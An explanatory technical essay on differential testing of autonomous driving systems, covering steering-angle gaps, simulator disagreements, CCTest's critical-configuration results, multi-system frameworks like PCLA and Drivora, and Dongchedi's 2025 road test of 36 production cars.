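The following invented series shows how much the results depend on the tester's settings. Two versions of a driving system process the same recording, and the tester reads their steering angles every half second.

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1° | 1° | 1° | 1° | 1° | 2° | 2° | 2° | 2° | 2° |
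| Version B | 1° | 2° | 9° | 1° | 2° | 5° | 5° | 6° | 6° | 2° |
| Gap | 0° | 1° | 8° | 0° | 1° | 3° | 3° | 4° | 4° | 0° |

The series contains a large, brief gap at 1.0 seconds and a smaller one that lasts from 2.5 to 4.0 seconds. The settings determine which of them the tester finds:

| Tolerance | One reading is enough | Three readings in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 2° | both gaps | the lasting gap |
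| 3.5° | the brief gap and the end of the lasting one | nothing |
| 5° | the brief gap | nothing |

Averaging over the whole series would not help, because the average is 2.4 degrees, just under the 2.5-degree limit that Ul Haq and colleagues used for open-loop errors.

They derived that limit from how far the car would drift. They assumed a speed of 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, and gave the car 2.7 seconds to move one metre off the lane centre, the time a driver might need to react and brake. Their figures fit a car that points slightly away from its lane and drives straight on:

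drift = speed × time × sin(angle)

At 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), an angle of 2.5 degrees (0.044 radians) produces a drift of about one metre in 2.7 seconds. At 90 km/h, it produces the same drift in 0.9 seconds, so a tolerance that is sensible in a town may be too loose on a motorway.

At 30 km/h, the formula gives a drift of about 0.6 metres for the brief gap in the table and 1.0 metre for the lasting one. By this estimate, the lasting gap is more serious, even though its peak is half as large. The estimate is rough because a car whose wheels stay turned follows a curve and drifts faster than the formula predicts, while a working driving system would detect the drift and steer back.

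Persistence checks also need to account for the direction of each gap and for brief interruptions. If version B steers 4 degrees to the left of version A, then 4 degrees to the right, then left again, each gap exceeds the tolerance, but the deviations largely cancel out. A check that ignores direction would treat this the same as a steady pull to one side. A single reading below the tolerance can also split a long disagreement into two runs that are each too short to count. Requiring four large gaps in any five consecutive readings, for example, would avoid this.

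A rule that keeps only long-lasting disagreements can also discard dangerous ones. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) compared two models with similar average errors on recorded data. One drove successfully, and the other crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. On the recording, the crashing model steered much like the other except for one large, short error in a turn. A tester could therefore flag moderate disagreements only if they last, and very large ones even if they are brief.

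### What a gap on recorded frames predicts

Ul Haq and colleagues ran Autumn, Chauffeur and a third Udacity network, Komanda, through 90 simulated scenarios each. Their counts show in more detail how open-loop errors relate to actual driving. In the table, a car counts as having strayed if it got about a metre or more from the lane centre.

| | Autumn | Chauffeur | Komanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of 2.5° or more, car strayed | 36 | 15 | 23 |
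| Error of 2.5° or more, car stayed close | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Error under 2.5°, car strayed | 40 | 57 | 53 |
| Error under 2.5°, car stayed close | 13 | 18 | 13 |

The car strayed in 74 of the 76 drives with a large open-loop error. In the other two, the error was barely over the limit and the road was too short for the car to drift further. But of the 224 drives in which the car strayed, 150 had a small open-loop error. In one of these, the error stayed below 1 degree on every image, but the small errors added up and the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre.

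Simple arithmetic connects these errors to the gap between two networks. If θ is the right angle, then

|f₁ − f₂| ≤ |f₁ − θ| + |f₂ − θ|

The gap between two networks' steering angles can't be larger than the sum of their errors. If they differ by 5 degrees on average over a drive, at least one has an average error of 2.5 degrees or more, and networks with errors of that size nearly always strayed in this study. A lasting 5-degree gap in lane keeping is therefore strong evidence that one of the networks would fail, though the tester doesn't know which. This reasoning applies only when there is a single correct steering angle, so it doesn't cover cases where one network follows a slow vehicle and the other passes it. It also doesn't show that networks with a small gap are safe.

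Testers could run far fewer simulations if they knew when to trust the open-loop result. To look for such conditions, Ul Haq and colleagues simulated over 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours. They trained a program to predict from the road, weather and surroundings whether open-loop and closed-loop results would agree. No rule that predicted agreement was right more than 71% of the time. The most reliable rule predicted that Autumn's two results would differ on curved roads, and they did in about 95% of those scenarios.

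Planned paths have the same problem, as the Bench2Drive scores suggested. *ChauffeurNet* (2018), which describes a planner unrelated to the Udacity network Chauffeur, compared a basic version with the full model on 10,000 recorded examples. The basic version's paths were closer to the human driver's, but the full model drove far better in closed loop. A tester who settled disagreements between them by trusting the version with the smaller recorded error would usually have picked the worse driver. *LaWanle* (2026) cited a benchmark with 28 kinds of safety-critical events, on which better open-loop scores did not reliably lead to better results.

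### Majority voting

When three or more systems process the same frame, the tester can take a vote. For steering angles, a simple method is to treat the median as correct and flag any system far from it as suspect. If three systems each err on 10% of frames, independently of one another, at least two will err on the same frame only 2.8% of the time, so a majority would usually be right.

Versions of one product are not independent, however, and their order matters. In this invented example, the right angle is 0 degrees in every row:

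| What happened | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 | V5 | Versions the vote blames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V5 introduced a fault | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° | 6° | V5, correctly |
| V5 repaired an old fault | 6° | 6° | 6° | 6° | 0° | V5, wrongly |
| V3 introduced a fault that remains | 0° | 0° | 6° | 6° | 6° | V1 and V2, wrongly |

A vote among versions is biased against improvements, because a repair is always in the minority at first. The table is more useful for finding where the output changes. In the first two rows, it changes between V4 and V5, so the developer knows which update to examine, and a person can then judge whether the new output is better.

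Voting also fails when more than one answer is right. If two systems pass a slow vehicle and a third stays behind it, the third is outnumbered but may also be driving well. With an even number of systems, the median can be worse than every individual answer. For example, if two systems steer left around an obstacle and two steer right, the median steering angle points straight at it.

Sometimes the vote correctly identifies the faulty system, but the fault wouldn't matter on a road. On several sets of simulated images, Chauffeur's average error exceeded 5 degrees while Autumn's and Komanda's stayed below 2.5. A vote would probably have correctly picked out Chauffeur, but Ul Haq and colleagues suspect that it had adapted too closely to the texture of real photographs. They matched simulated drives with similar stretches of real video. In about a third of the pairs, Chauffeur's average error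 was more than 2.5 degrees larger on the simulated images, and it was never that much larger on the real ones. For the other two networks, the errors differed by that much in fewer than 5% of the pairs.

Outside evidence can replace a vote among the systems in deciding which disagreements matter. CoCoMagic judges a difference by whether a version breaks a metamorphic relation. *Arguing Machines* uses human drivers' reactions. It compares Tesla's Autopilot with its own steering network on 420 hours of driving in which Autopilot controlled the car. The recordings include 6,500 disengagements, moments when the driver chose or had to take back control. If disagreements cluster around these moments, they probably point to difficult situations.

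A driver taking over is better evidence of an error than a disagreement between two machines, but it is an imperfect oracle. Drivers also take over to leave the road, and an inattentive driver may not react to a real error. Disengagements occurred about once every four minutes. If a tester counted any disagreement in the ten seconds before a disengagement as a success, flags placed at random would succeed about 4% of the time, so a useful method has to do clearly better.

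### How often one planner is clearly better

A scoring program can measure how often the choice between two systems matters. *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of RecogDrive, an end-to-end driving system. They differ only in their visual backbone, which turns the camera image into features for the planner. One uses a vision-language model, trained on images and text, and the other uses a vision transformer that processes only images. The planners have the same design and training schedule but separate weights.

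Two versions of a driving system, one vision-language and one vision-only, planned paths for the same scenes in NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving. NAVSIM gives each path a score from 0 to 100 based on factors such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. The vision-language version averaged 90.80 and the vision-only version 88.88.

Ang and colleagues counted a decisive win when one version's path scored over 20 points more than the other's. The vision-language version had 257 such wins and the vision-only version 253, each about 2–3% of the scenes. With a stricter threshold of 50 points, the counts were 159 and 153. In the great majority of scenes, then, the choice of version made little difference to the score.

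The paths still differed in style. The vision-language version was faster in about 66% of scenes, and the human driver's speed often lay between the two. A differential test based on the distance between paths would flag many of these differences with a tight tolerance, although few of them affect the score much. The 2–3% is a share of all scenes, whereas the chance that a given disagreement matters depends on how many disagreements the test flags at its chosen tolerance.

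The two versions have nearly equal numbers of decisive wins, so judging an update by its average score alone can be misleading. Replacing the vision-only version with the vision-language one would raise the average score by almost two points but give a much worse path in 253 scenes. A differential test can find such scenes, which can't be seen from the average.

Some differences between the paths are random. RecogDrive's planner is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise, so the same version can plan different paths for the same scene. To see how much this matters, Ang and colleagues gave the vision-language version several attempts and kept the path with the best score:

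| Paths to choose from | Score of the best path |
|---|---|
| 1 from the vision-language version | 90.80 |
| 3 from the vision-language version | 91.57 |
| 6 from the vision-language version | 91.95 |
| 1 from each version | 93.58 |

Choosing between the two versions helped far more than six attempts by one of them, so most of the benefit comes from real differences between the versions. But repeated attempts also helped somewhat, so a tester who runs each version only once may mistake some random variation for an effect of the update.

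The best-path scores also depend on knowing which path is better. Predicting this from the networks' internal features hardly worked, with a top score of 90.96. A separate network trained to score the finished paths reached 91.75, achieving about a third of the possible gain over the vision-language version alone. A tester therefore learns more from the two paths than from the networks' internal features, but even the trained scoring network often picks the wrong path.

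Averaging the two paths scored 91.18, better than either version alone. If the versions had often chosen opposite ways around an obstacle, averaging should have caused many collisions. Most of their disagreements were therefore probably variations on the same manoeuvre, at least in this benchmark, where both versions learned from the same data.

### When the simulator causes the disagreement

In a closed-loop test, the simulator itself can cause differences, because small variations in timing between it and the driving system may change the result from one run to the next. Researchers testing CoCoMagic therefore reran the tests that had raised alarms.

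A few repetitions are not always enough to show whether two versions really differ. Suppose a tester runs each version five times in the same scenario, and the old one crashes once and the new one three times. This is weak evidence that the new version is worse, because if both were equally likely to crash, four crashes in ten runs would be split at least this unevenly about half the time. If the old version never crashed and the new one crashed every time, the chance of such an uneven split would be under 1%.

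Repeating a test doesn't help when the simulator is consistently unrealistic. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran the same lane-keeping system in three simulators, on the same 70-metre road with three curves. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity's simulator but left it in BeamNG and Donkey. A tester who used only one simulator would have seen no sign that the result depended on it.

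The MultiSim tool searches for failures that occur in more than one simulator. It evolves road shapes, described by the angles and lengths of five segments, and runs each road in two simulators. The search favours roads that differ in shape from earlier ones and make the car stray far from the lane centre, by similar distances, in both simulators. A test counts as a failure if the car gets more than 2.2 metres from the lane centre in both. The researchers then ran a sample of the failures five times in a third simulator and called a failure valid only if it occurred every time.

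The MultiSim study tested DAVE-2, TCP, which steers using both a camera image and planned waypoints, and a vision transformer. On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 65% for an earlier method that searches in two simulators separately and merges the results, and 47% for searches in a single simulator.

Comparing validity rates favors MultiSim over single simulators, because a valid failure has to occur in all three simulators and MultiSim has already checked two of them before the rate is calculated. The number of valid failures is a fairer measure. For DAVE-2, the number found by MultiSim's best pair, BeamNG and Donkey, did not differ significantly from the number found by any single simulator in the same time, but the pair left far fewer false alarms to check. For TCP, the pair of BeamNG and Udacity found significantly more valid failures than Udacity or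 Donkey alone.

The best pair also depended on the driving system. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures were valid for DAVE-2 and 98% for the vision transformer, but only about a quarter for TCP. With BeamNG and Udacity, TCP's figure was 80%. Even the 99% may be too high, because Udacity's simulator did the final check for that pair. Sorokin and colleagues noticed that its car couldn't steer as sharply as those in the other simulators, so almost any failure on a difficult road would recur there.

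They recommend using an odd number of simulators so that a majority can settle disagreements. As with a vote between driving systems, the majority may agree only because its members share a flaw. For example, Udacity and Donkey both run on the Unity engine and model the car as a rigid body, while BeamNG models it as deformable. If the two Unity simulators agree with each other but not with BeamNG, a shared simplification may be the reason.

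### Predicting which tests simulators will disagree on

Running every test in two simulators takes a lot of time, so Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a road's shape whether BeamNG and Donkey would disagree about the result. For DAVE-2, they used 580 roads where the simulators agreed and 572 where they disagreed. The sets for the other driving systems were similarly balanced. The best classifier, a random forest, had an AUC between 0.81 and 0.89. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher disagreement score to a randomly chosen road where the simulators disagree than to one where they agree. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect classifier would reach 1.

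MultiSim then skipped any road for which the predicted probability of disagreement was above 0.7:

| System | AUC | Valid failures per run, without and with classifier | Share valid, without and with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 0.89 | 23.0 and 25.3 | 98.5% and 92.9% |
| Vision transformer | 0.81 | 15.5 and 15.8 | 98.1% and 97.9% |
| TCP | 0.86 | 4.1 and 8.3 | 25.9% and 44.3% |

The paper reports an average improvement of about 38%, but the number of valid failures rose by only 10% for DAVE-2 and 2% for the vision transformer. Nearly all of the gain comes from TCP, whose results varied a lot across six runs.

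In differential testing, filtering out simulator disagreements may also discard the roads on which an update to the driving system matters most. When the researchers mapped the roads by curvature and number of turns, the predicted disagreements lay between the roads that the car handled and those on which it failed. On these borderline roads, a small difference in the simulated physics can decide the outcome, and a small difference between two versions of a driving system probably can too. A tester comparing versions might instead keep these roads and repeat the tests on them more often.

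Agreement can also be high mainly because neither simulator reports a failure. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared fast, simple simulators with slow, detailed ones on 592 scenarios. The simple ones give the driving system the exact positions of obstacles and use simplified vehicle physics. Each pair of simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini, a compact version of Autoware, and on 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion planner from the Technical University of Munich. In nearly all of these cases, the simulators agreed that there was no failure. Both reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios.

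According to the study's precision and recall figures, fewer than one in ten failures in the simple simulators also occurred in the detailed ones, and the simple simulators reproduced at most about a quarter of the detailed simulators' failures. (According to its text, the simple simulators missed failures more often than they raised false alarms, but these figures imply the opposite.) So two versions that both pass in a simple simulator may behave differently in a detailed one.

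The tool SimFusion predicts whether a simple and a detailed simulator will agree on each scenario, and uses the detailed one when agreement looks doubtful. It found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator. However, it also missed some failures. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of the scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% of those with emergency braking for a pedestrian and 16% of those with FrenetiX failed in the detailed one.

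Even a detailed simulator replaces the real car with a model. *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024) tested openpilot first in software alone and then with a real vehicle on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that let a car drive in place. In the software-only tests, the car responded more sharply to openpilot's commands, and when it followed another vehicle, it steered more aggressively and was on average further from the lane centre. The tests with the real vehicle also exposed a safety-critical situation that the software-only tests would have missed.

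## Complete driving systems in the same dangerous situations

Independently built driving systems brake and accelerate differently, so a scene that is easy for one can be impossible for another. From 15 metres per second (54 km/h), Apollo needs 31.7 metres to stop, and the autopilot built into the CARLA simulator needs 15.8. If a stopped car stood 25 metres ahead, only Apollo would hit it, and the tester would learn little except that Apollo brakes more gently. To avoid this, *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) uses critical configuration testing (CCTest), which calculates, for each system, difficult situations that it can handle safely.

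### Wait or go

CCTest concentrates on the moment when a driver stops being cautious and goes. It covers four situations: merging onto a main road, changing lanes, crossing a main road at a yield sign, and reaching a traffic light that has just turned yellow. To work out what a car can safely do, the tester needs three functions:

- B(v), the distance the car needs to stop from speed v
- AT(v, x), the time it needs to cover a distance x while accelerating from speed v
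- AV(v, x), the speed it has reached by then

Li and colleagues derived these functions from the acceleration limits in the software of Apollo, Autoware and the autopilot of LGSVL, another simulator. CARLA's autopilot has no such explicit limits, so they measured its braking distance by moving an obstacle further away until the car stopped without hitting it.

In the merging situation, the car under test is at a distance xₑ from the merging point and has speed vₑ. Another vehicle approaches on the main road at the speed limit vₗ, at a distance xₐ from the merging point. A third vehicle stands on the main road, a distance x_f beyond that point. The car can safely wait if

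B(vₑ) ≤ xₑ

It can safely go if

B(vₗ) + vₗ · AT(vₑ, xₑ) ≤ xₐ and B(AV(vₑ, xₑ)) ≤ x_f

The first of these two conditions leaves the approaching vehicle enough room to brake once the car has merged, and the second leaves the car enough room to stop behind the third vehicle.

Suppose Apollo approaches the merging point at 5 metres per second, and the speed limit on the main road is 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second). Apollo needs 6.1 metres to stop, so the test starts it that far from the merging point. If it accelerates, it gets there in about 1.1 seconds. The approaching vehicle covers 24.6 metres in that time and needs another 59.5 metres to brake, for a total of 84.1 metres. Apollo can therefore go if the approaching vehicle is at least 84.1 metres away and the standing one is at least 7.6 metres beyond the merging point, and otherwise it can wait.

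The tester then varies both distances between 0 and 320 metres in steps of 40 metres, adding finer steps where the car switches from waiting to going. In this example, Apollo switched at about 85 metres, close to the calculated value, and never crashed.

Apollo did less well from a standstill at the merging point, where the calculated distance is 59.5 metres. It waited when the approaching vehicle was 85 metres away, and it merged safely at 95 metres. At 90 metres, if the road beyond was clear for at least another 90 metres, it pulled out just as the other vehicle arrived and hit its side. All eight of Apollo's collisions in the merging tests happened at this distance. A random test would rarely find them, because a distance drawn uniformly from 0 to 320 metres falls between 85 and 95 only about 3% of the time.

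### Judging each system separately

If Apollo waits and Autoware goes, an ordinary differential test reports a disagreement, and someone has to decide which system was right. In CCTest both may be right, because the tester only checks whether each drive ended in a collision or broke a rule, such as the rule against stopping inside an intersection. Since the car could have waited safely, a system that crashes is at fault whatever the others did. The tester therefore doesn't need a majority vote, and a mistake that all the systems share still counts as a failure.

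As in DoppelTest, the same system controls both moving vehicles, so any collision between them counts against it.

This set-up also limits the comparison, because the systems face the same kind of problem at similar difficulty but don't receive identical inputs. Apollo and Autoware each meet another copy of themselves, starting at distances calculated from their own braking and acceleration. A system that brakes weakly gets more room, so CCTest would not reveal braking that is too weak for real traffic.

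The method's second check works like a metamorphic relation. If a car can merge safely in front of a vehicle 70 metres away, it should also be able to do so when the vehicle is 120 metres away. Apollo broke this rule when it approached at 15 metres per second. It mostly went first when the other vehicle was 65 to 85 metres away, waited at 90 to 150 metres, and went first again from 160 metres. At the middle distances, the other vehicle had time to move sideways within its lane and pass first. At the shorter distances, the other vehicle stopped and let Apollo merge. No crashes occurred, but a tester who had tried only 70 and 160 metres would have wrongly assumed that Apollo also went first at 120.

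A system that passes at one speed may still fail at a lower one. When Apollo brakes from 20 metres per second, it needs another 20.4 metres to stop once it has slowed to 15. But if it starts braking at 15, it needs 31.7 metres, because its braking force builds up gradually. Autoware and CARLA's autopilot behave the same way to a lesser degree, so testers need to test each speed separately.

### Apollo, Autoware and two simulator autopilots

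Across the four systems, Li and colleagues ran 14,506 tests and found defects in 3,962, or 27%. These are the shares of tests with a defect, calculated from their counts:

| Situation | Apollo | Autoware | CARLA | LGSVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0.8% | 18.0% | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| Lane change | 33.3% | 0% | 17.5% | 10.5% |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 55.4% | 38.8% | 47.5% | 58.1% |
| Crossing at a traffic light | 27.9% | 16.7% | 0% | 100% |

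No system did best in every situation. Apollo had by far the fewest defects when merging and the most when changing lanes. Of its 894 lane-change defects, 667 were failures of the software itself, which none of the other systems had, and in another 212 tests it stopped halfway and blocked the other vehicle.

The zero defect counts overstate how well the systems drove. Autoware had no lane-change defects because it never changed lanes, even when the other lane was clear. CARLA's autopilot crossed safely at traffic lights when it started slowly, but at starting speeds of 10 metres per second or more it always stopped, even when it had time to cross. In most of the traffic-light tests, by contrast, LGSVL's autopilot set off on green, braked when the light turned yellow and stopped in the middle of the intersection.

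The ranking also depends on what a tester counts. At yield signs, Apollo broke a rule in 500 tests but never crashed. Autoware had 8 collisions there, CARLA's autopilot 84 and LGSVL's 129. Counting only collisions would put Apollo first in this situation, but it is third in the table.

These percentages do not estimate how often a system would fail on the road, because the tests concentrate on the most difficult distances and the tester adds more wherever the outcome changes. Autoware behaved the same way in every lane-change test, so it got only 381, compared with Apollo's 2,688. An erratic system therefore gets more tests where its behaviour varies, which can raise its defect rate.

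### Four end-to-end driving systems

A year later, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025), the same team applied the method to four systems with different designs: InterFuser, Transfuser, MILE and LMDrive. MILE's network outputs steering and acceleration directly. The other three combine camera images with laser scans and plan a path, which a conventional controller follows. LMDrive plans with a language model, and InterFuser adds a safety module that adjusts the car's speed to nearby traffic.

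All four driving systems are slow. LMDrive and MILE reach 6.5 metres per second, InterFuser 5 and Transfuser only 4 (about 14 km/h). Their tests therefore started at 0 or 4 metres per second, whereas some earlier tests started at 20. Li and colleagues point out that low speeds can hide design faults.

The results also varied between runs because CARLA can produce slightly different sensor data for the same situation, so the researchers ran every test five times. In one merging test, InterFuser's five runs ended in four different ways: it waited safely, merged safely, hit the approaching vehicle, or was hit by it. The results varied most near the switch from waiting to going, where most of the collisions also happened.

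All four systems could both wait and merge safely in some of the merging tests, though Transfuser and LMDrive sometimes left the road. In the lane-change tests, Transfuser, MILE and LMDrive were too cautious to use safe gaps. InterFuser changed lanes but had collisions over a wide range of distances. At yield signs, none of these four systems ever waited safely, although three of the four modular systems did. LMDrive often turned right when it should have gone straight.

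InterFuser and MILE scored misleadingly well on the traffic-light tests, largely because they ignored the light. They nearly always crossed safely after it turned yellow, but when Li and colleagues gave them a light that stayed red, both drove through it. CCTest missed this fault because it generates only difficult tasks, and stopping at a steady red light is easy.

Transfuser always stopped at the light, which was the right decision. It had five seconds to clear the intersection, three while the light was yellow and two while every direction had red. At its top speed of 4 metres per second, it would have needed all five seconds to cross the 20-metre intersection, plus the time to reach it.

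Li and colleagues conclude that the end-to-end and modular systems have comparable overall failure rates, though the difference in speeds makes this a loose comparison. They also found that all four end-to-end systems sometimes failed a test after passing a harder one. Among the modular systems, only Apollo did this. But Li and colleagues had removed most of the randomness from the modular systems, for example by switching off Apollo's parallel processing. In InterFuser's merging tests from a standstill, each of the four failures of this kind occurred in only one of five runs. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from randomness rather than how well they drive.

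### The same four systems on long routes

Researchers more often compare such systems on the CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark with long routes through simulated traffic. Its score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each incident. A system that completes 90% of a route, hits one vehicle (0.6) and runs one red light (0.7) scores 90 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 37.8.

Li and colleagues ran the four systems on four sets of Leaderboard routes. InterFuser scored highest on all four sets and Transfuser second highest, even though Transfuser caused more collisions in ordinary traffic than any of the others. The tested system lost points for a collision no matter who caused it, and background vehicles caused 25 of the 104 collisions in ordinary traffic.

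The two methods found different faults, so a comparison based on only one would have missed important differences between the systems. The Leaderboard recorded no merging collisions for InterFuser, Transfuser or LMDrive, while CCTest produced them for all four systems. However, the Leaderboard detected that some systems ran red lights and stop signs. It also showed that InterFuser stopped well before the intersection at red lights, so it sometimes waited through several light changes and ran out of time.

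### Running one scenario on many systems

Preparing several systems for the same test used to take a lot of programming because the Leaderboard's code controls the whole simulation, including where other vehicles appear, and requires an old version of CARLA. *PCLA* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and Tonella, 2025) separated nine trained driving systems from that code. The tester supplies a vehicle, a route and the name of a system, and the software returns that system's steering, throttle and brake commands for each frame. The tester can switch to another system by changing only the name.

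PCLA lets the tester decide whether to carry out these commands. In principle, one system could drive while several others, connected to the same car, output the commands they would give at each moment. Unlike in an ordinary closed-loop comparison, all of them would then respond to the same scene, but only the system controlling the car would be tested in closed loop.

The nine systems come from only three research projects, so they are less varied than nine independent systems would be. Four are versions of TransFuser++ and its relatives, four belong to the NEAT family, and one is InterFuser. Systems from the same project may share training data and design choices, and therefore mistakes. PCLA includes 17 separately trained sets of weights for the nine systems. A tester can use them to measure how much two copies of one design differ when only the random start of their training changed,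 and then check whether two different designs differ more.

*Drivora*, published in January 2026, is broader. It includes 12 driving systems, with modular, end-to-end and vision-language designs, and five existing search methods. All of them use one scenario format, which lists the weather, the duration of each traffic-light phase, and the waypoints and starting time of every road user. This format can express scenarios from many different tools because even a complicated manoeuvre, such as a truck overtaking, can be written as a list of positions.

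Drivora runs its parallel simulations in containers (isolated software environments). The number of scenarios it completes in a given time grows almost in proportion to the number of parallel simulations. A tester can also put several copies of one system on the same road. In one demonstration, three copies blocked one another and none could move. In another, a vision-language system stood still for a long time because it mistook a speed-limit sign for a stop sign.

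The choice of CARLA version can distort a comparison between driving systems. Drivora runs each system in the version it was built for, so differences between the simulators may make two systems behave differently. PCLA runs all of its systems in the latest version, where a system may drive worse because the images no longer look quite like those in its training data.

### Dongchedi's test of 36 production cars

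Carmakers rarely release their driving software, so comparing production cars usually means driving them. In July 2025 the Chinese car platform Dongchedi, backed by the technology company ByteDance, tested the driver-assistance systems of 36 models from more than 20 brands. It used 15 hazard scenarios, six on a closed section of real highway and nine on city roads. People designed the scenarios to resemble typical accidents, without using a program to search for speeds or distances at which the cars would behave differently, or calculating them as in CCTest.

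In the highway scenarios, according to Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test*, the cars had to cope with:

- a vehicle ahead that suddenly changes lanes, revealing a stopped car
- a construction site that closes the lane
- a truck that sticks out into the lane next to a construction site at night
- an unlit car across two lanes at night, as if after a crash
- a vehicle that merges aggressively from an on-ramp
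- a boar that runs across the road

Reports give different numbers of highway tests. The figure of 216 is 36 cars times six scenarios, and Electrek's headline uses it as the number of crashes. In the article, Electrek calls that poetic license and explains that many cars skipped some tests. For example, the Mercedes C-Class damaged its radar in the boar test and couldn't continue. For some of the harder scenarios, Dongchedi used only the best car of each brand.

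The best count is in ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate*, which reports that the cars passed 44 of 183 highway tests (24%). They failed the other 139, so there can't have been 216 crashes. In the city, 26 cars passed 103 of 233 tests (44%). No car passed every scenario.

The boar was the hardest obstacle, and only Tesla's Model X avoided it. Without that car, all the cars would have failed in the same test, showing no clear disagreement. Electrek also reports that cars from many brands often swerved before braking, even with traffic in the next lane, and then had too little time to stop. *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (Luo, 2025) reports that 47% of the cars avoided danger at the night-time construction site with the truck, and 58% stopped for a child who ran into the road.

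### Differences between brands and within them

Tesla's Model 3 and Model X each passed five of the six highway scenarios, the best result. Profit's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025) reports that the Denza Z9GT and the Aito M9 each failed three and that Xiaomi's SU7 passed only one. Fifteen models passed none, according to Luo. Together, the two Teslas passed 10 of 12 highway tests, while the other cars passed 34 of 171. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce such a large gap, though differences in how the tests were run could have contributed.

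Cars of the same brand also differed. The Model X avoided the boar but drove into the construction site. The Model 3 hit the boar, but TechNode's *Tesla tops China state broadcaster driver assistance test* (2025) says it was much better than the other 35 systems at detecting a construction barrier. In the city, the Model X passed eight of nine scenarios and the Model 3 passed five. Electrek notes that the two cars may have had different versions of Tesla's software.

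Among Aito's cars, the expensive M9 passed three of six highway tests, the M8 passed one of six, and the cheaper M7 passed two of five. The M7 passed the truck scenario, which the M9 failed.

These smaller differences are weak evidence, because each car tried each scenario only once. The M9 and M8 passed four of their 12 tests between them. If those passes had fallen at random among the 12 tests, one car would have had at least three of them more than half the time. InterFuser's four different outcomes in five runs show that one system's results can vary widely even in a simulator, where the tester controls far more than on a highway.

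A car that passes a scenario half the time would get a different result about half the time when the test is repeated. Dongchedi's results therefore can't show whether the M7 handles trucks better than the M9 or was just luckier that night.

### What critics said about the controls

Critics also questioned whether the cars had faced the same conditions. ChinaEVHome reports complaints that speed and following distance differed between models, and suspicions that people had intervened in some tests. Other critics considered the scenarios too extreme to represent normal driving. Luo also reports claims that the sensors were blocked in some tests.

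The complaint about speed could be serious, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 69 metres to stop from 120 km/h but 48 metres from 100 km/h. With an obstacle 60 metres ahead, the slower car would stop in time and the faster one would crash, even if both ran the same software.

Following distance is harder to judge. Dongchedi's test driver often remarked that the cars were following too closely before a crash. If the driver-assistance system chose that distance, it belongs in the result as part of the system's behaviour. If the testers chose different distances for different cars, the comparison is unfair.

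Dongchedi replied that it had tested all the cars under standardized conditions, with one attempt per scenario. Luo reports that it also stressed that the results apply only to these scenarios, not to a system's overall ability, and that it had not meant to rank or discredit any brand. Limiting the results to these scenarios is reasonable, but it doesn't settle the dispute about speeds and distances. Measurements of each car's speed and distance from the hazard would settle it.

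Such measurements would also show which failures the cars could have avoided. In every highway scenario, at least one car got through, but that doesn't prove that another could have stopped from a higher speed or a shorter distance. A tester who knew each car's braking distance and reaction time could calculate whether it could have stopped, much as CCTest does.

Dongchedi's design also can't separate the effect of a model's software from the effect of the particular car tested. Two cars of the same model can differ in software version, camera alignment, tyres and brakes. To measure how much these differences affect the results, a tester would have to run several cars of each model through each scenario several times. If two Model 3s differed from each other as much as a Model 3 differed from a Model X, the gap between the Model 3 and the Model X would be weak evidence of a difference between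 the models.

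## How comparing systems differs from testing one model's robustness

Comparing systems reveals no error when they all make the same mistake, as almost happened with the boar in Dongchedi's test. A robustness test misses outputs that were already wrong before the input changed.

### What each test checks

A robustness test starts from an input x and allows any change up to a limit δ. A steering network f is robust at x, with tolerance ε, if

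|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ

The double bars stand for the size of the change, often measured as the largest change to any single pixel. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) lets each pixel value change by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range. For the output, *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) uses a tolerance of 0.3 on the scale from −1 to 1, or 7.5 degrees, because a steering change of that size clearly turns the car the wrong way.

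The condition covers every permitted x′, and even a small image has too many to try, so testers search for a violation. Finding one disproves robustness at x, but failing to find one doesn't prove it.

A comparison requires |f₁(x′) − f₂(x′)| ≤ τ instead. The seed x no longer appears, so x′ can be any distance from it. Pei and colleagues saw this as a major advantage. They argued that adversarial testing has to stick to changes too small to see, because a visible change might alter the right answer, and a person would then have to check the image. A comparison can use images with a much darker road or a partly blocked lens without that check.

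This freedom is limited because the altered image must still show a scene on which reliable driving systems should agree. In complete darkness, two networks may output different steering angles without either being wrong. A tester with only one model can also use large changes, as long as a metamorphic relation defines how the output should respond.

| | Robustness test | Comparison of systems |
|---|---|---|
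| Outputs compared | One model's, before and after a change | Several systems', on the same input |
| Main assumption | The change leaves the right answer the same | Sound systems give similar answers |
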